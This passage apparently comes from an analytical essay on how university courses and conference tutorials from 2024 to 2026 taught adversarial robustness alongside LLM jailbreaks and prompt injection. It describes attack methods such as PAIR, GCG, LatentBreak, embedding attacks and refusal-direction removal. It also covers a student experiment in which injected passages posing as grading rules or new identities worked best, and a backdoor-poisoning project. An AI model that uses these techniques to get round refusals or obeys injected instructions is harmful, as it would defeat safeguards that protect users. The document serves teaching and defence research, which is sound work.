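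| **Threat models** | Attacker poisons training data, writes inputs, extracts private data or copies the model | White-box, grey-box and black-box | White-box and black-box; one message or many; model or whole system |
| **Time on attacks and defences** | 140 of 190 minutes, with the two mixed in each part | 75 of 180 minutes on attacks, 40 on causes and defences | About 55 of 180 minutes on attacks and testing, 110 on guardrails and steering |
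| **Evaluation** | No separate part | No separate part | Testing tools, within the 30 minutes on security |
| **Readings** | 11 works, 7 by instructors | The group's own survey | No general list; references in some slides |

The division of time is approximate because the 2025 guardrail sessions also covered attacks, but the emphasis clearly moved from listing attacks in 2024 to protecting products in 2025.

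The terms were less settled. *LLM Safety* (2025) puts toxic content, bias, privacy leaks and false information under "safety", and jailbreaks and prompt injection under "security". Yet the dialogue slides from the same tutorial present a well-known jailbreak attack under the heading "Prompt Injection Attacks". The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because better refusals may stop a jailbreak but won't necessarily stop a model from obeying a harmless-looking instruction from the wrong person.

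### No perturbation set, and no fixed idea of success

*LLM Security*, from the 2025 tutorial, gives the most formal definition of a jailbreak in the three tutorials. A model M refuses a harmful prompt P, and the attacker tries to find a modified prompt P′ that makes M produce the harmful response. This is close in form to the pig and airliner example, with P as the original picture and P′ as the altered one.

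But the definition doesn't limit how far P′ may be from P, and there is no standard for judging the response. The instructors complain that there are too many lists of forbidden content, including one with 314 risks, and two filters built on different lists can reasonably classify the same reply differently.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. The instructors give two reasons why it is harder to interpret than an error rate on images. First, a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Second, the rate depends on what the attacker asks for, even when the attack and the model stay the same. An attack that works on 90% of requests for one kind of content and 10% for another scores 50%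 on an even mixture, but 82% if nine-tenths of the requests are of the first kind.

A company may respond to a published jailbreak within days by changing the software around its model, so a later test of the same product is a test of a different system. The instructors therefore separate tests of models from tests of systems, and regard downloadable models as the closest thing to a model on its own. Experiments on downloadable models are easier to repeat, but their results are less informative about the products people use.

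Derczynski's tool garak, which contains more than 150 attacks, deals with the lack of a fixed scale by grading on a curve. It runs each test on a group of recent models and reports

Z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model resists 67% of the attempts and the group averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its Z is −1.3. If the group instead averages 50%, its Z is +1.7. Z helps a company choose between models, but not decide whether any of them is safe enough. The instructors acknowledge that a model can have a high Z on a test where every model does badly.

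They also distinguish benchmarking from discovery. A benchmark is repeatable, but researchers overfit to it and it goes out of date. Discovery means finding new failures, and one success is enough. They say that new attacks tend to appear first in small online communities and reach social media within about a week. Preprints, often claiming novelty, follow after one to three months, and academic publications come later. If that is typical, many jailbreak ideas came from people who had probably never attended a tutorial, although academic training may still have shaped how researchers turned those ideas into experiments.

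### Whether students learn how the defences were broken

Image researchers had learned to judge a defence by the best attack designed against it. These tutorials apply that lesson most clearly to circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025), the developer collects one set of examples with harmful outputs and another with harmless ones. Further training pushes the model's internal activity on the harmful examples towards something else, such as a random direction or a refusal, while leaving its activity on the harmless examples unchanged. The slides describe the defence as "attack agnostic" because it acts on harmful output, whatever prompt produced it.

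The same slides then report that Schwinn and colleagues broke it with a 100% success rate by changing only an attack's optimiser and starting point. They used an embedding attack. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and this attack adjusts those numbers directly, much as PGD adjusts pixels. The case closely resembles those of 2018 and 2020, in which poorly chosen attacks had made defences look strong.

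The slides nevertheless conclude that circuit breakers are "quite robust" for a method of this kind. That may be fair for a chatbot on a website, where users can send text but can't edit embeddings, but not for a downloadable model, where they can also edit embeddings. The slides don't separate the two cases, although starting with a threat model would make the distinction clear.

The security slides examine other defences less critically. They present SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies, without an attack designed to beat it. They also show filters on a model's inputs and outputs, the best of which reduced attack success from 79.8% to 2.4%. They compare these defences to aircraft engines, which are safe partly because they have several protective systems. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker, unlike a mechanical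 fault, can search for messages that get past every filter. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but an attacker who searches for messages that both miss can succeed more often.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues taught two watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that help its owner detect copies, and explained that an attacker can defeat both by replacing words with synonyms. They also presented two methods that one of the instructors, Lei Li, had helped invent. They described one method's signal as difficult to remove and the other's as easy to detect, but their outline mentions no attack on either. Students learned that watermarks can fail, but they would have learned more if the instructors had also tried to break Li's methods.

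Automated testing only partly fills the gap. Like AutoAttack for images, a fixed collection of attacks such as garak's catches careless defences but can't include attacks designed for a new kind of defence. The 2025 slides also describe programs that revise their prompts after each refusal. Adapting to the model's replies is useful, but these programs don't necessarily use information about how the defence works.

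The nearest thing to adversarial training is a method in the agent slides called Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate verifier scores each exchange. The slides write the game as

min over the attacker's prompt x, max over the defender's reply y, of r(x, y)

where r is the safety score. Kolter and Mądry put the two players in the opposite order, with the attacker inside. The order here suits a single exchange, since the model replies after it has read the prompt. It is too hopeful as a description of security, because a released model stays the same while attackers study it for months. The instructors report that training against a changing attacker made the model more robust than training against a fixed one, with little loss on harmless requests. They describe the alternative, repeated rounds of attack and repair, as an "eternal cat-and-mouse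 game".

Students in Vienna could thus see one good example of an adaptive attack and several tools for finding failures. They got no procedure for attacking their own defences, such as the one Carlini, Tramèr and others had set out for image classifiers in a checklist and worked cases.

### Later tutorials, to 2026

The main conferences did not continue the series in 2026, as far as their programmes show. ACL's *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) contains six tutorials, none on attacks or jailbreaks. The closest, on "knowledge control", covers removing or editing what a model has learned, and its abstract mentions no attacker. EACL's *Tutorials* (2026), from the European chapter's meeting in Rabat, lists four, all on other subjects. NAACL appears in neither of that year's joint calls for tutorials and seems not to have met. ACL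 invited tutorial proposals until 1 June 2026 for EMNLP, a large conference on empirical methods held in Budapest, but it is unclear whether the organisers chose one on security.

This does not necessarily mean that interest had faded. Chen and colleagues had justified their 2024 proposal partly by saying that no ACL tutorial had covered the topic well in four years, which was no longer true by 2026. Specialists could also now meet at the First Workshop on LLM Security, held alongside ACL 2025 in Vienna. Derczynski and Muhao Chen helped edit its proceedings.

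Smaller and regional conferences did offer successors. *Beyond Guardrails* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2025) is a half-day tutorial on safety across languages and media, prepared for a conference in Mumbai that December. *Hack the Agent* (2026), for a language-processing conference in Bulgaria, concentrates on prompt injection and on attacks that cross languages. It uses documented incidents as case studies and teaches a defence that limits what an agent can do, so that a successful injection causes less harm. In *Words As Weapons*, Reddy's hands-on tutorial at a general AI conference, students reproduce three prompt-injection scenarios and then build a defence for each.

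## The Penn lecture and the ICML 2025 tutorial: jailbreaks as a search problem

The ACL tutorials set no limit on how far a jailbreak may depart from an ordinary prompt and no standard for judging the reply. Alex Robey, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, defined jailbreaks more exactly in a guest lecture on 12 February 2024. He formulated a jailbreak as the solution to an optimisation problem, much as Kolter and Mądry had done for attacks on images, but with a judge in place of the correct label. In July 2025 he helped teach a tutorial on jailbreaks at ICML.

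### Image attacks and jailbreaks in one course

The course Robey visited, Trustworthy Machine Learning, had just covered image classifiers in two lectures. The slides for the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 5* (2024) summarise robustness as "similar images ⇒ same label". The lecture compares this with control engineering, where a slight change in a sensor reading should not drastically change a controller's commands. The attack is Kolter and Mądry's inner maximisation, with the model's own answer as the label y.

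Eight of the 40 slides cite Kolter and Mądry's tutorial, including all those on FGSM and PGD. A later slide applies the formula to language. The attacker has a list of allowed substitutions, such as synonyms, and looks for the sentence that raises the loss most. This is the same attack as on images, with words in place of pixels, because the attacker still searches a fixed set of allowed changes.

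The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 6* (2024), which came just before Robey's lecture, covers min-max training, Danskin's theorem and a defence called randomised smoothing. The reading list for the university's *CIS 7000* (2024) has the same order, with papers on image robustness followed directly by two on jailbreaks, an attack and a defence, both co-written by Robey. The list omits both the 2018 re-test of defences by Athalye and colleagues and the 2020 study of adaptive attacks, so students read about several defences but not about how people break them.

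The tentative schedule for the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), a later version of the course, puts "Jailbreaking LLMs" on 4 February, after lectures on adversarial robustness, robust training and verification. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main ways developers train models to refuse, comes on 6 April. The course description lists robustness and AI alignment as separate topics, and the schedule groups jailbreaks with robustness. A teacher could just as reasonably present jailbreaks as failures of alignment training, so that students learn how refusals work before learning how attackers get around them. Shortly before term, the reading list still had the same two jailbreak papers, both from 2023.

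### Robey's definition

Robey began with a map of adversarial machine learning that runs from "more synthetic" to "more realistic" problems. Adversarial robustness is at the synthetic end and dates from about 2012. Jailbreaking is at the realistic end, under AI safety, and dates from about 2023.

In his definition, the attacker has a goal G, such as obtaining false information about a disease. The attacker sends a prompt P, and the model returns a response R = LLM(P). A judge, written JB(R, G), gives 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's problem is then

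maximise over P: Pr[ JB(LLM(P), G) = 1 ]

The formula uses a probability because a model's reply to the same prompt can vary. A prompt that succeeds in 30 of 100 runs scores about 0.3.

Robey classified attacks by what the attacker knows, whether the search is automated, and what is searched. An attack can search over tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads, or over whole prompts that a person could have written. He then asked whether an attack could be black-box, readable and automated all at once, and presented PAIR, an attack from his own group. As with Biggio's grid, students could see a gap and think about what might fill it. Robey used the gap as a teaching device, since his group had published PAIR the year before.

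### The two formulas, term by term

| | Image attack | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker chooses** | A change δ to a given picture x | The whole prompt P |
| **Allowed set** | Changes no larger than ε | Any text the model accepts |
| **Objective** | Loss(x + δ, y) | Probability that the judge returns 1 |
| **Fixed reference** | The label y | The goal G |
| **Test of success** | The model's label differs from y | The judge marks the response as objectionable |

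The limit ε makes the attacker's task harder, but it is also meant to ensure that the altered picture still shows a pig, so that "airliner" must be a mistake. A jailbreak needs no such guarantee, because the harm is in the reply, whatever the prompt looks like. Robey can therefore leave out the limit, but the judge then has to replace both the limit and the label as the test of whether an attack succeeded.

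Without a distance limit, robustness is harder to guarantee. A certificate for an image covers every image within distance ε of it, but a certificate against jailbreaks would have to cover every message a user could send. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ messages of just 20 tokens. An unlimited search also allows successes that mean little. For example, a user who already has a forbidden text could ask the model to copy it out, and a judge given only the reply may count this as a jailbreak, though the user has learned nothing.

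Text is also discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so PGD's small steps have no direct equivalent. The judge's verdict also jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can use a smoother substitute. In one of Robey's examples, the judge only checks the reply for a particular wording. The log-probability of that wording is a sum with one term per token, and it equals the negative of the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training. The result is close to the image formula, but the attacker is now optimising the reply's wording rather than its harmfulness.

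Robey's formula describes only the attacker. If a developer trained a model simply to make this probability small, the best model would refuse everything. Kolter and Mądry's min-max formula doesn't have this problem, because a classifier that calls every picture a pig has a high loss on the airliners. Robey makes up for the gap with a list of four aims for a defence:

- It should reduce the success of attacks, including adaptive ones.
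- The model should still be able to write realistic text.
- It should avoid retraining and use few extra queries.
- It should work on white-box and black-box models and on different kinds of data.

A jailbreak defence therefore needs at least two scores, one for the attacks it stops and one for the ordinary requests it still answers. The first score is easy to misread without the second.

### The judge and its errors

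Robey lists three ways to judge a language model's response. The program can look for a particular string of words, ask another language model such as ChatGPT, or use a classifier trained for the purpose, such as Llama Guard. The string check takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts a reply as a jailbreak even if the reply starts out compliant and then says nothing harmful. The other two can take meaning into account, but they rely on trained models that make mistakes.

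Suppose an attack produces 100 responses, of which 10 are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 10% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 harmful and 9 harmless responses, so half of the reported jailbreaks are harmless, and the researcher reports a success rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%.

If p is the true rate, t the share of harmful responses the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, then

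reported rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

For this judge, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1:

| Truly harmful, of 100 | Reported as harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 82 |

The judge makes weak attacks look stronger and strong attacks look weaker. It also understates the effect of defences, so one that cuts truly harmful responses from 10 to zero appears to cut them only from 18 to 10. A researcher who knows t and f can solve the equation for p, which gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.10 in the first example. To estimate t and f, people have to read a sample of the responses, and both rates may change with the model, the attack or the kind of request.

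A search amplifies the judge's errors because it keeps whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and an attacker tries up to ten prompts for each goal, stopping when the judge flags a reply as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags each reply with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the attacker will report success on about 65% of the goals. Image attacks don't have this problem, because trying more pictures doesn't make a correct label look wrong. It therefore seems wise to use one judge for the search and another to count successes, preferably with people checking some of the replies.

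### Smoothing pictures and smoothing prompts

Robey drew on image robustness for a defence as well as a definition. He considered the field's two main methods, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and suggested smoothing as the starting point for defending against jailbreaks.

In *Lecture 6*, students had learned how smoothing works on pictures. The defender takes any classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If there are two classes and f gives the winning label with probability p, no change smaller than

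R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. R is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 99.9%, R is about 3.1σ, as in the earlier example of a flat decision boundary. The proof finds the classifier that an attacker could flip most easily for a given p. Its boundary turns out to be flat and at right angles to the attack, so the guarantee holds for any network, however complicated.

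In practice the defender has to estimate p from samples and use a cautious lower bound. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, and R falls to about 2.5σ. The University of Pennsylvania slides also describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

SmoothLLM, the defence by Robey and colleagues that NVIDIA's instructors later taught in Vienna, adapts randomised smoothing to text by altering q% of the characters in each of N copies of a prompt. It judges the reply to each copy and returns one that agrees with the majority verdict. It needs no retraining or access to the parameters, so it suits a company that rents access to a model. Robey's comparison of methods lists the goal of SmoothLLM as empirical robustness and that of randomised smoothing as certified robustness, so the method carried over to text more easily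 than the guarantee did.

The defence relies on the fragility of attacks that add a string of garbled characters to a request. Without the defence, these attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 52% on Llama 2, two models with downloadable weights. Altering 5 to 10% of the characters brought both rates below 5%.

A vote helps only against fragile prompts. If an altered copy of a prompt still produces a harmful reply 20% of the time, a majority of 11 copies will do so only about 1% of the time. But if an attacker finds a prompt whose altered copies succeed 60% of the time, a majority will succeed about 75% of the time, so the vote makes matters worse. A readable prompt may well survive a few typing errors, because language models are good at understanding misspelled text. Robey's slides also include a test against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, but PAIR was not designed specifically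 to defeat smoothing. An adaptive attacker would search for prompts that keep working when misspelled.

The defence also contains a judge. If a researcher uses the same judge to evaluate the defence, any harmful reply that the judge misclassifies as safe will both pass the defence and count as safe in the results. According to a report in *MIT Technology Review*, by February 2025 Robey favoured protecting models with several different but overlapping defences.

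### The ICML 2025 tutorial

Robey ended his Penn lecture by discussing leaderboards, and his group was then developing one for jailbreaks, called JailbreakBench. The title of the ICML tutorial, *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems: Attacks, Defenses, and Evaluations*, lists the lecture's three parts in the same order. The tutorial was one of twelve held in Vancouver on Monday 14 July 2025, according to AIhub's *What’s on the programme at #ICML2025?* (2025). The presenters were Hamed Hassani of Penn and Google, Amin Karbasi of Yale and Robust Intelligence, and Robey, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon University and was also affiliated with Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models.

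According to the ICML abstract, the instructors would review recent attacks, defences and evaluations, together with their mathematical foundations. They would also discuss open problems, since they considered those foundations to be in their infancy, and walk through open-source Python code for leading algorithms, much as Kolter and Mądry had done for images. Such code is harder to learn from than the digit experiment, where a student can check the robust error by comparing predictions with labels. For jailbreaks, the student also has to choose a judge and find out how often it is wrong. If the judge is a commercial model, the result may change when the company updates it.

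The tutorial also covered agents and robots. According to its abstract, future attacks may, in the worst case, aim at self-replication or at making a model seek power. Robey's formula can cover these cases if R is a list of actions rather than text. Judging may then become easier in one way, because a log can show whether an agent sent a private file. But sending that file may be harmless if the owner gave permission, so the judge also needs context. For a robot, that includes whether it could carry out the command and who was nearby.

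Defenders can also intervene at the level of a robot's actions. George Pappas, one of Robey's doctoral advisers, has worked with his group on RoboGuard, which restricts a robot's actions with specific rules. Such a defence doesn't need to recognise every harmful prompt, but someone has to write rules that cover the harmful actions.

### Whether two years of attacks made models safer

The abstract says that two years of work on attacks and defences had "resulted in safer models". As evidence, it says that OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models are significantly robust against a variety of jailbreaks, but it adds that acceptable safety remains "a work in progress". Kolter (2025) also described progress on robustness to jailbreaks in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, an invited talk at ICLR. Biggio was more pessimistic in a keynote that October.

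Published attacks plausibly helped companies find weaknesses, but the abstract's examples don't show how much. The companies also changed their models' training, size and safety data over those two years, and outsiders can't easily separate the effects. Robey's results from 2024 suggest that some of the robustness came earlier. PAIR had low success rates against Llama 2, Claude 1 and Claude 2, all released by July 2023, when the two years had barely begun. Robey attributed the low rates to safety training.

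A model can also resist a variety of attacks and still be vulnerable to the best one. The same lecture reported that the garbled-character attack succeeded 52% of the time on Llama 2, which had looked safe against a different search. And the progress may not have extended to the tutorial's newer subjects. In November 2024, eight months before the tutorial, Robey told *IEEE Spectrum* that jailbreaking AI-controlled robots was "alarmingly easy".

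### Successors in 2026

ICML did not repeat the tutorial in 2026. The closest in topic that Vernade and White announced was *Unlearning Data at Scale*, but ICML had places for so few tutorials that this is only weak evidence of how much interest there is in jailbreaks. NeurIPS (2026) chose its tutorials separately, with decisions due on 7 August, so ICML's list can't show whether the large machine-learning conferences have dropped the topic.

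The clearest successors are at computer-vision conferences. Li, Li and Ye's CVPR 2026 tutorial, *Towards Safe Multi-Modal Learning*, covers threat models, adversarial attacks, jailbreaks and defences for systems that combine text, images, audio and video. They argue that these systems have safety problems that "differ fundamentally" from those of models with one kind of input. At ECCV, the European vision conference, Franchi's *From Hallucination Detection to Adversarial Defense* (2026) had a four-hour slot on 9 September for the safety of language models and of models that also process images. Images restore a smooth input space, so an attacker who knows such a model's parameters can again use gradients to alter the pixels, but the model's reply is still text that someone has to judge.

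## Cagliari 2026 and Harvard 2025: image attacks and jailbreaks taught as one subject

Two recent classes taught image attacks and jailbreaks together but connected them differently. In Cagliari, Fabio Brau and Raffaele Mura presented jailbreaks as a later form of the optimisation problem behind evasion attacks. At Harvard, Boaz Barak and Nicholas Carlini drew more on the history of computer security. The Harvard class is one of the few that a student has described publicly.

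### The Cagliari tutorial

Brau and Mura's *From Evasion to Jailbreak* (2026) was a tutorial on 9 February at TAIC, a workshop in Cagliari on trustworthy AI for cybersecurity. Biggio helped organise TAIC, whose website gives evasion and jailbreaks as its two examples of attacks. TAIC's *Workshop Program* doesn't list the tutorial, so it is unclear how long it lasted or who attended. About two-thirds of the tutorial's slides are on language models, whereas the materials for Biggio's 2024–25 course include lectures on evasion, poisoning and privacy but none on language models.

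The first part starts with Biggio's grid of attacks and then covers PGD, obfuscated gradients and adversarial training. It also has a chart of six ways an attack can fail, with remedies and signs a tester can observe. Some of these failures come from the obfuscated gradients described in 2018, and others are ordinary programming errors. In a "silent success", for example, the attack finds a working adversarial example partway through its search but returns a later one that doesn't work, so the tester wrongly counts the model as robust.

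Another lesson concerns attacks that use several surrogate models and then refine the result by querying the target. Brau and colleagues compared eight published methods with a simple baseline that runs PGD on the surrogates' average loss and never queries the target. The published methods did worse than the baseline in every setting.

Certification gets its own segment, which reflects Brau's doctoral research. One approach is to build a network whose scores can't change quickly. Suppose no score can change by more than the distance the input moves. If "cat" leads "dog" by 1, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 before "dog" can catch up, so the answer is certified within that distance.

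### What crosses over to language models

Brau and Mura name three changes in the move from image classifiers to language models. The attacker alters words or tokens instead of pixels, and wants harmful output instead of a wrong label. The defender has to protect a system of tools, interfaces and users as well as the model.

| Taught for images | What happens to it in the part on language models |
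|---|---|
| White-box and black-box attackers | Kept, with gray-box attacks in between |
| Attack as optimisation | Kept, but over text |
| Gradient steps | Altered: the gradient only suggests which tokens to try |
| Correct label | Replaced by a judge |
| Perturbation budget | Dropped |
| Chart of attack failures | Dropped |
| Certified robustness | Dropped |
| Adversarial training | Mentioned in one line |

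The jailbreak formula has the same parts as Robey's, but the method changes. For example, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an attack that adds garbled text to a request. Its loss is the negative log-probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

LatentBreak, which Mura helped develop, again limits the changes an attack can make. It replaces words only with others of similar meaning, choosing those that bring the model's internal representation of the request closer to that of a harmless one. Brau and Mura point out that earlier attacks produce meaningless suffixes or long templates, and that a fixed template is easy to detect. The attack therefore needs the limit to get past a filter, much as a spammer's message has to stay readable in Biggio and Roli's examples.

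The last attacks in the tutorial change the model itself. Researchers had found that the difference between a model's average internal representations of harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction", and that removing it suppresses refusals. Brau, Mura and colleagues extended this to several directions. These attacks don't fit the grid from the first part, which has rows only for altering test data and training data. The list of attacker capabilities from NIST, the US standards institute, fits better because it includes control of the model's parameters.

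The students also tried to trick a fictional airline's chatbot into giving them a free ticket, and then to make a commercial model answer a harmful request. Brau and Mura used the two exercises to distinguish jailbreaks from other prompt injections. The airline exercise is a prompt injection that produces no harmful content, while a jailbreak is a prompt injection aimed at the model's safety training. Their usage is close to NIST's broad one.

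### The missing budget

In their closing slide, Brau and Mura complain that language models have "no notion of the attack budget", which makes it hard to measure robustness against attackers of different strengths. For image models, a budget provides a common scale for comparison that nobody has for chatbots. Brau and Mura report how much noise is enough to halve an image model's accuracy. Converted from decibels, the typical change per pixel is about 5% of the brightness range for MNIST digits and 0.08% for ImageNet photographs.

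The complaint seems slightly overstated, because a tester can limit an attacker's effort instead of distance. The tutorial covers PAIR, for example, which was introduced in a paper with "twenty queries" in its title. Plotting attack success against the number of queries would give the kind of security evaluation curve that Biggio and Roli teach. It would not put every attacker on one scale, though, since a white-box search may need no queries to the target.

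Dropping the chart of attack failures is harder to justify, because a jailbreak search can also find a working prompt along the way but return one that fails. Brau and Mura instead give students the general advice to test against the strongest possible attacker and treat the result as an upper bound on robustness. They also say that most jailbreak techniques can help defenders, but don't work through an example.

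In a talk at the same workshop, Giulio Rossolini argued that adversarial attacks shouldn't be treated as a universal worst-case test, because safety also depends on how probable a failure is and how it affects the whole system, according to the abstract in TAIC's programme. This objection is strong for a car's camera, where the usual problems are bad weather and dirt, but weaker for a chatbot, because a user can choose the worst input and share it with others.

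### Harvard: readings and principles

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety, covered adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection and security in its third lecture, on 18 September. Barak teaches at Harvard and also works at OpenAI. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, spoke by video. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the course had about 70 students, roughly half of them undergraduates.

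The fullest account of the lecture is by Cakar, a third-year undergraduate in statistics and physics, who paraphrases most of what the speakers said and summarises the readings. One of these, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), connects image attacks with language models. Carlini co-wrote it, and the Cagliari slides also cite it. It reports that the text attacks of the time were too weak to test aligned models properly, but that small changes to a picture could make a model that accepts images produce almost any harmful text. The other readings were a paper on extracting training data from language models, two chapters of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, and a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights from theft. The readings covered spies, criminals and insider threats, but apparently not adversarial training or certified robustness.

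Barak's part of the lecture taught general principles of defence:

- Don't rely on keeping the design secret.
- Treat any known attack as a lower bound on what attackers can do.
- Design security into a system instead of adding it afterwards.
- Use several layers of defence, so that one failure isn't fatal.
- Prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of model weights. Where harm is reversible, as with bank fraud, detection may be enough.
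- Make security easy to use, or people will work around it.

Barak's main example of how attacks improve was MD5, a function from 1991 that computes a short fingerprint of a file. In 1993 researchers found a weakness in one of its components. By 2004 researchers could make two inputs with the same fingerprint in an hour on a cluster of computers, and by 2006 in a minute on a laptop. In 2012 investigators discovered malware that had used the flaw to forge a Microsoft certificate. Many people had dismissed the early attacks as academic, and many practitioners saw adversarial examples the same way.

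Barak worried that prompt injection would be "the buffer overflow of the 2020's". In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to take control. Programmers patched individual cases for decades before they turned to languages that prevent the error. Carlini described a similar solution for prompt injection, in which one model reads the untrusted document but can't take actions, and a second model can take actions but never sees the document. If the document contains a hidden instruction to send somebody's bank details, the model that reads it can't carry it out.

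### Carlini's comparison with image attacks

Carlini distinguished a vulnerability from an exploit. He and his colleagues had found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word many times made it reveal memorised training data at about 150 times the usual rate. A monitor that stops such repetition blocks this exploit, but the vulnerability remains because the model still contains the data. Similarly, a filter that blocks one published jailbreak stops an exploit without removing the vulnerability behind it.

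He also described GCG as an extension of earlier work on images. In Cakar's summary, the attack adjusts the numbers that represent each word and then moves to the nearest real word, which makes it sound almost like PGD. Brau and Mura's description is closer to the published method. Either Carlini or Cakar simplified the attack, and the simplified version makes the two subjects look more alike than they are.

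A student asked whether robustness would be as hard to achieve for language as it had been for images. Carlini thought it was very hard, but probably somewhat easier than for images, because attackers usually can't see a commercial model's gradients and image researchers had set up their problem in a way that favoured the attacker. Biggio's keynote a month later was less hopeful, but it was about how hard a model's security is to measure, while Carlini was discussing how hard models are to defend.

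Carlini's example of a useful defence was a pair of classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks replies. He said a couple of thousand people had tried to get past them, and only a few had found prompts that worked for all the most dangerous requests. He called this defence "very much a patch" and said he would prefer a universal one but didn't know how to build it. He also repeated his old comparison with cryptography, where reviewers would reject a paper whose evidence was that several people had tried for a few hours and failed.

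### The students' experiment

In *Week 3 Adversarial Robustness*, three students, Hahami, Jain and Ibrahimović (2025), describe their test of whether extra reasoning protects a model from prompt injection. Their prompt contains a factual question and a marked passage that the model is told to ignore. The passage is meant to make it answer "42" instead. A program can check for the number, which avoids the problem of an unreliable judge.

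The students asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 700 candidate passages in ten styles, such as appeals to emotion and claims of authority. They then tested the passages on a small OpenAI model with questions from three datasets, using a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries many options and gradually favours those that succeed most. The most successful passages posed as grading rules or assigned the model a new identity, and the same passage did best on two of the datasets. Hahami and colleagues had included grading rules and promises of reward because they might resemble messages used in training models. The results are consistent with that guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

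Cakar concludes that reinforcement learning can discover complex attacks that people might not think of. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the bandit only chose among passages that another model had already written.

For the defence, the students put the winning passages into 1,000 prompts per dataset and gave them to another OpenAI model, o3-mini, at low and high reasoning effort. Hahami and colleagues write that more reasoning "helps", whereas Cakar says it didn't reduce successful attacks as much as the class had hoped, or as much as a paper co-written by Barak had suggested. Both accounts could be right if the reduction was small. Neither gives the success rates. With 1,000 prompts per setting, the students could have detected a difference of about five percentage points.

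Both accounts use the same example, a question about Argentine president Raúl Alfonsín's first labour minister. The model answered "42" with low effort and "José Carlos Romero" with high effort. Cakar calls the second answer correct, but the minister was Antonio Mucci. The model had resisted the injection but still got the question wrong, and counting only the answers of "42" would miss that error.

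The students also chose the passages on one model and tested them on another, without searching again for passages that work at high effort. Even a large reduction would have shown only that these particular passages had stopped working. Image researchers had learned not to judge a defence this way, but three volunteers preparing a 15-minute presentation could not be expected to do everything. Rinberg says that these presentations took a lot of work, earned no credit and needed more guidance from the staff. Barak (2025), in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, valued them partly because students also presented approaches that failed.

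### What the students took away

Cakar called the paper on image attacks "a natural extension" of earlier computer vision research, but was surprised that changes to a picture could affect the text in seemingly unrelated ways. The training-data attack left a worse impression because researchers could show that it worked but not explain why. Cakar hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would eventually let researchers search for such weaknesses systematically. Carlini had been more doubtful and had told the class that interpretability is much harder than adversarial machine learning.

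Cakar also applied Barak's rule about secrecy to OpenAI, Barak's other employer. OpenAI keeps a private version of the document that sets out how its models should behave, partly so that users can't argue their way around it, and Cakar gives this as an example of relying on obscurity. The write-up ends with Cakar's judgement that AI security is "reactive, rather than proactive". Biggio and Roli use the same contrast, though nothing suggests that Cakar took it from them.

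The anonymous evaluations cover the whole course, so the effect of the security lecture cannot be separated from that of the other twelve. In a survey by Harvard (2025), 23 of 35 students rated the course excellent, and three comments praised Carlini by name among the guest speakers. One student objected that the course took industry's work on safety "as gospel" and wanted more chances to question the guests. Of 32 students, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work quite a bit or very much.

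Of the 19 projects in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), one improved a jailbreak attack and another studied backdoors. The jailbreak group replaced GCG's search over separate tokens with a continuous approximation, which made the attack more like an image attack and 43 times faster. It worked on Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters but not on those with 12 billion or more. The backdoor group trained 175 copies of a language model on different amounts of poisoned data and found that the backdoor worked half the time when 3.6% of the examples were poisoned.

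These projects show that some students could extend the methods they had encountered, but students who competed for a place in an AI safety course may already have been interested in such work. One class without a comparison group can't show whether learning about image attacks made anyone better at studying jailbreaks.

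## Authors, syllabuses and benchmarks that link image robustness to jailbreak research

Several people who worked on image robustness later worked on jailbreaks, and some courses and at least one benchmark connect the two subjects. These links show that methods and habits carried over, but they are much weaker evidence that tutorials contributed.

### Researchers who changed topic

Carnegie Mellon University names Kolter as an author of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 paper that set off research on automated jailbreaks.

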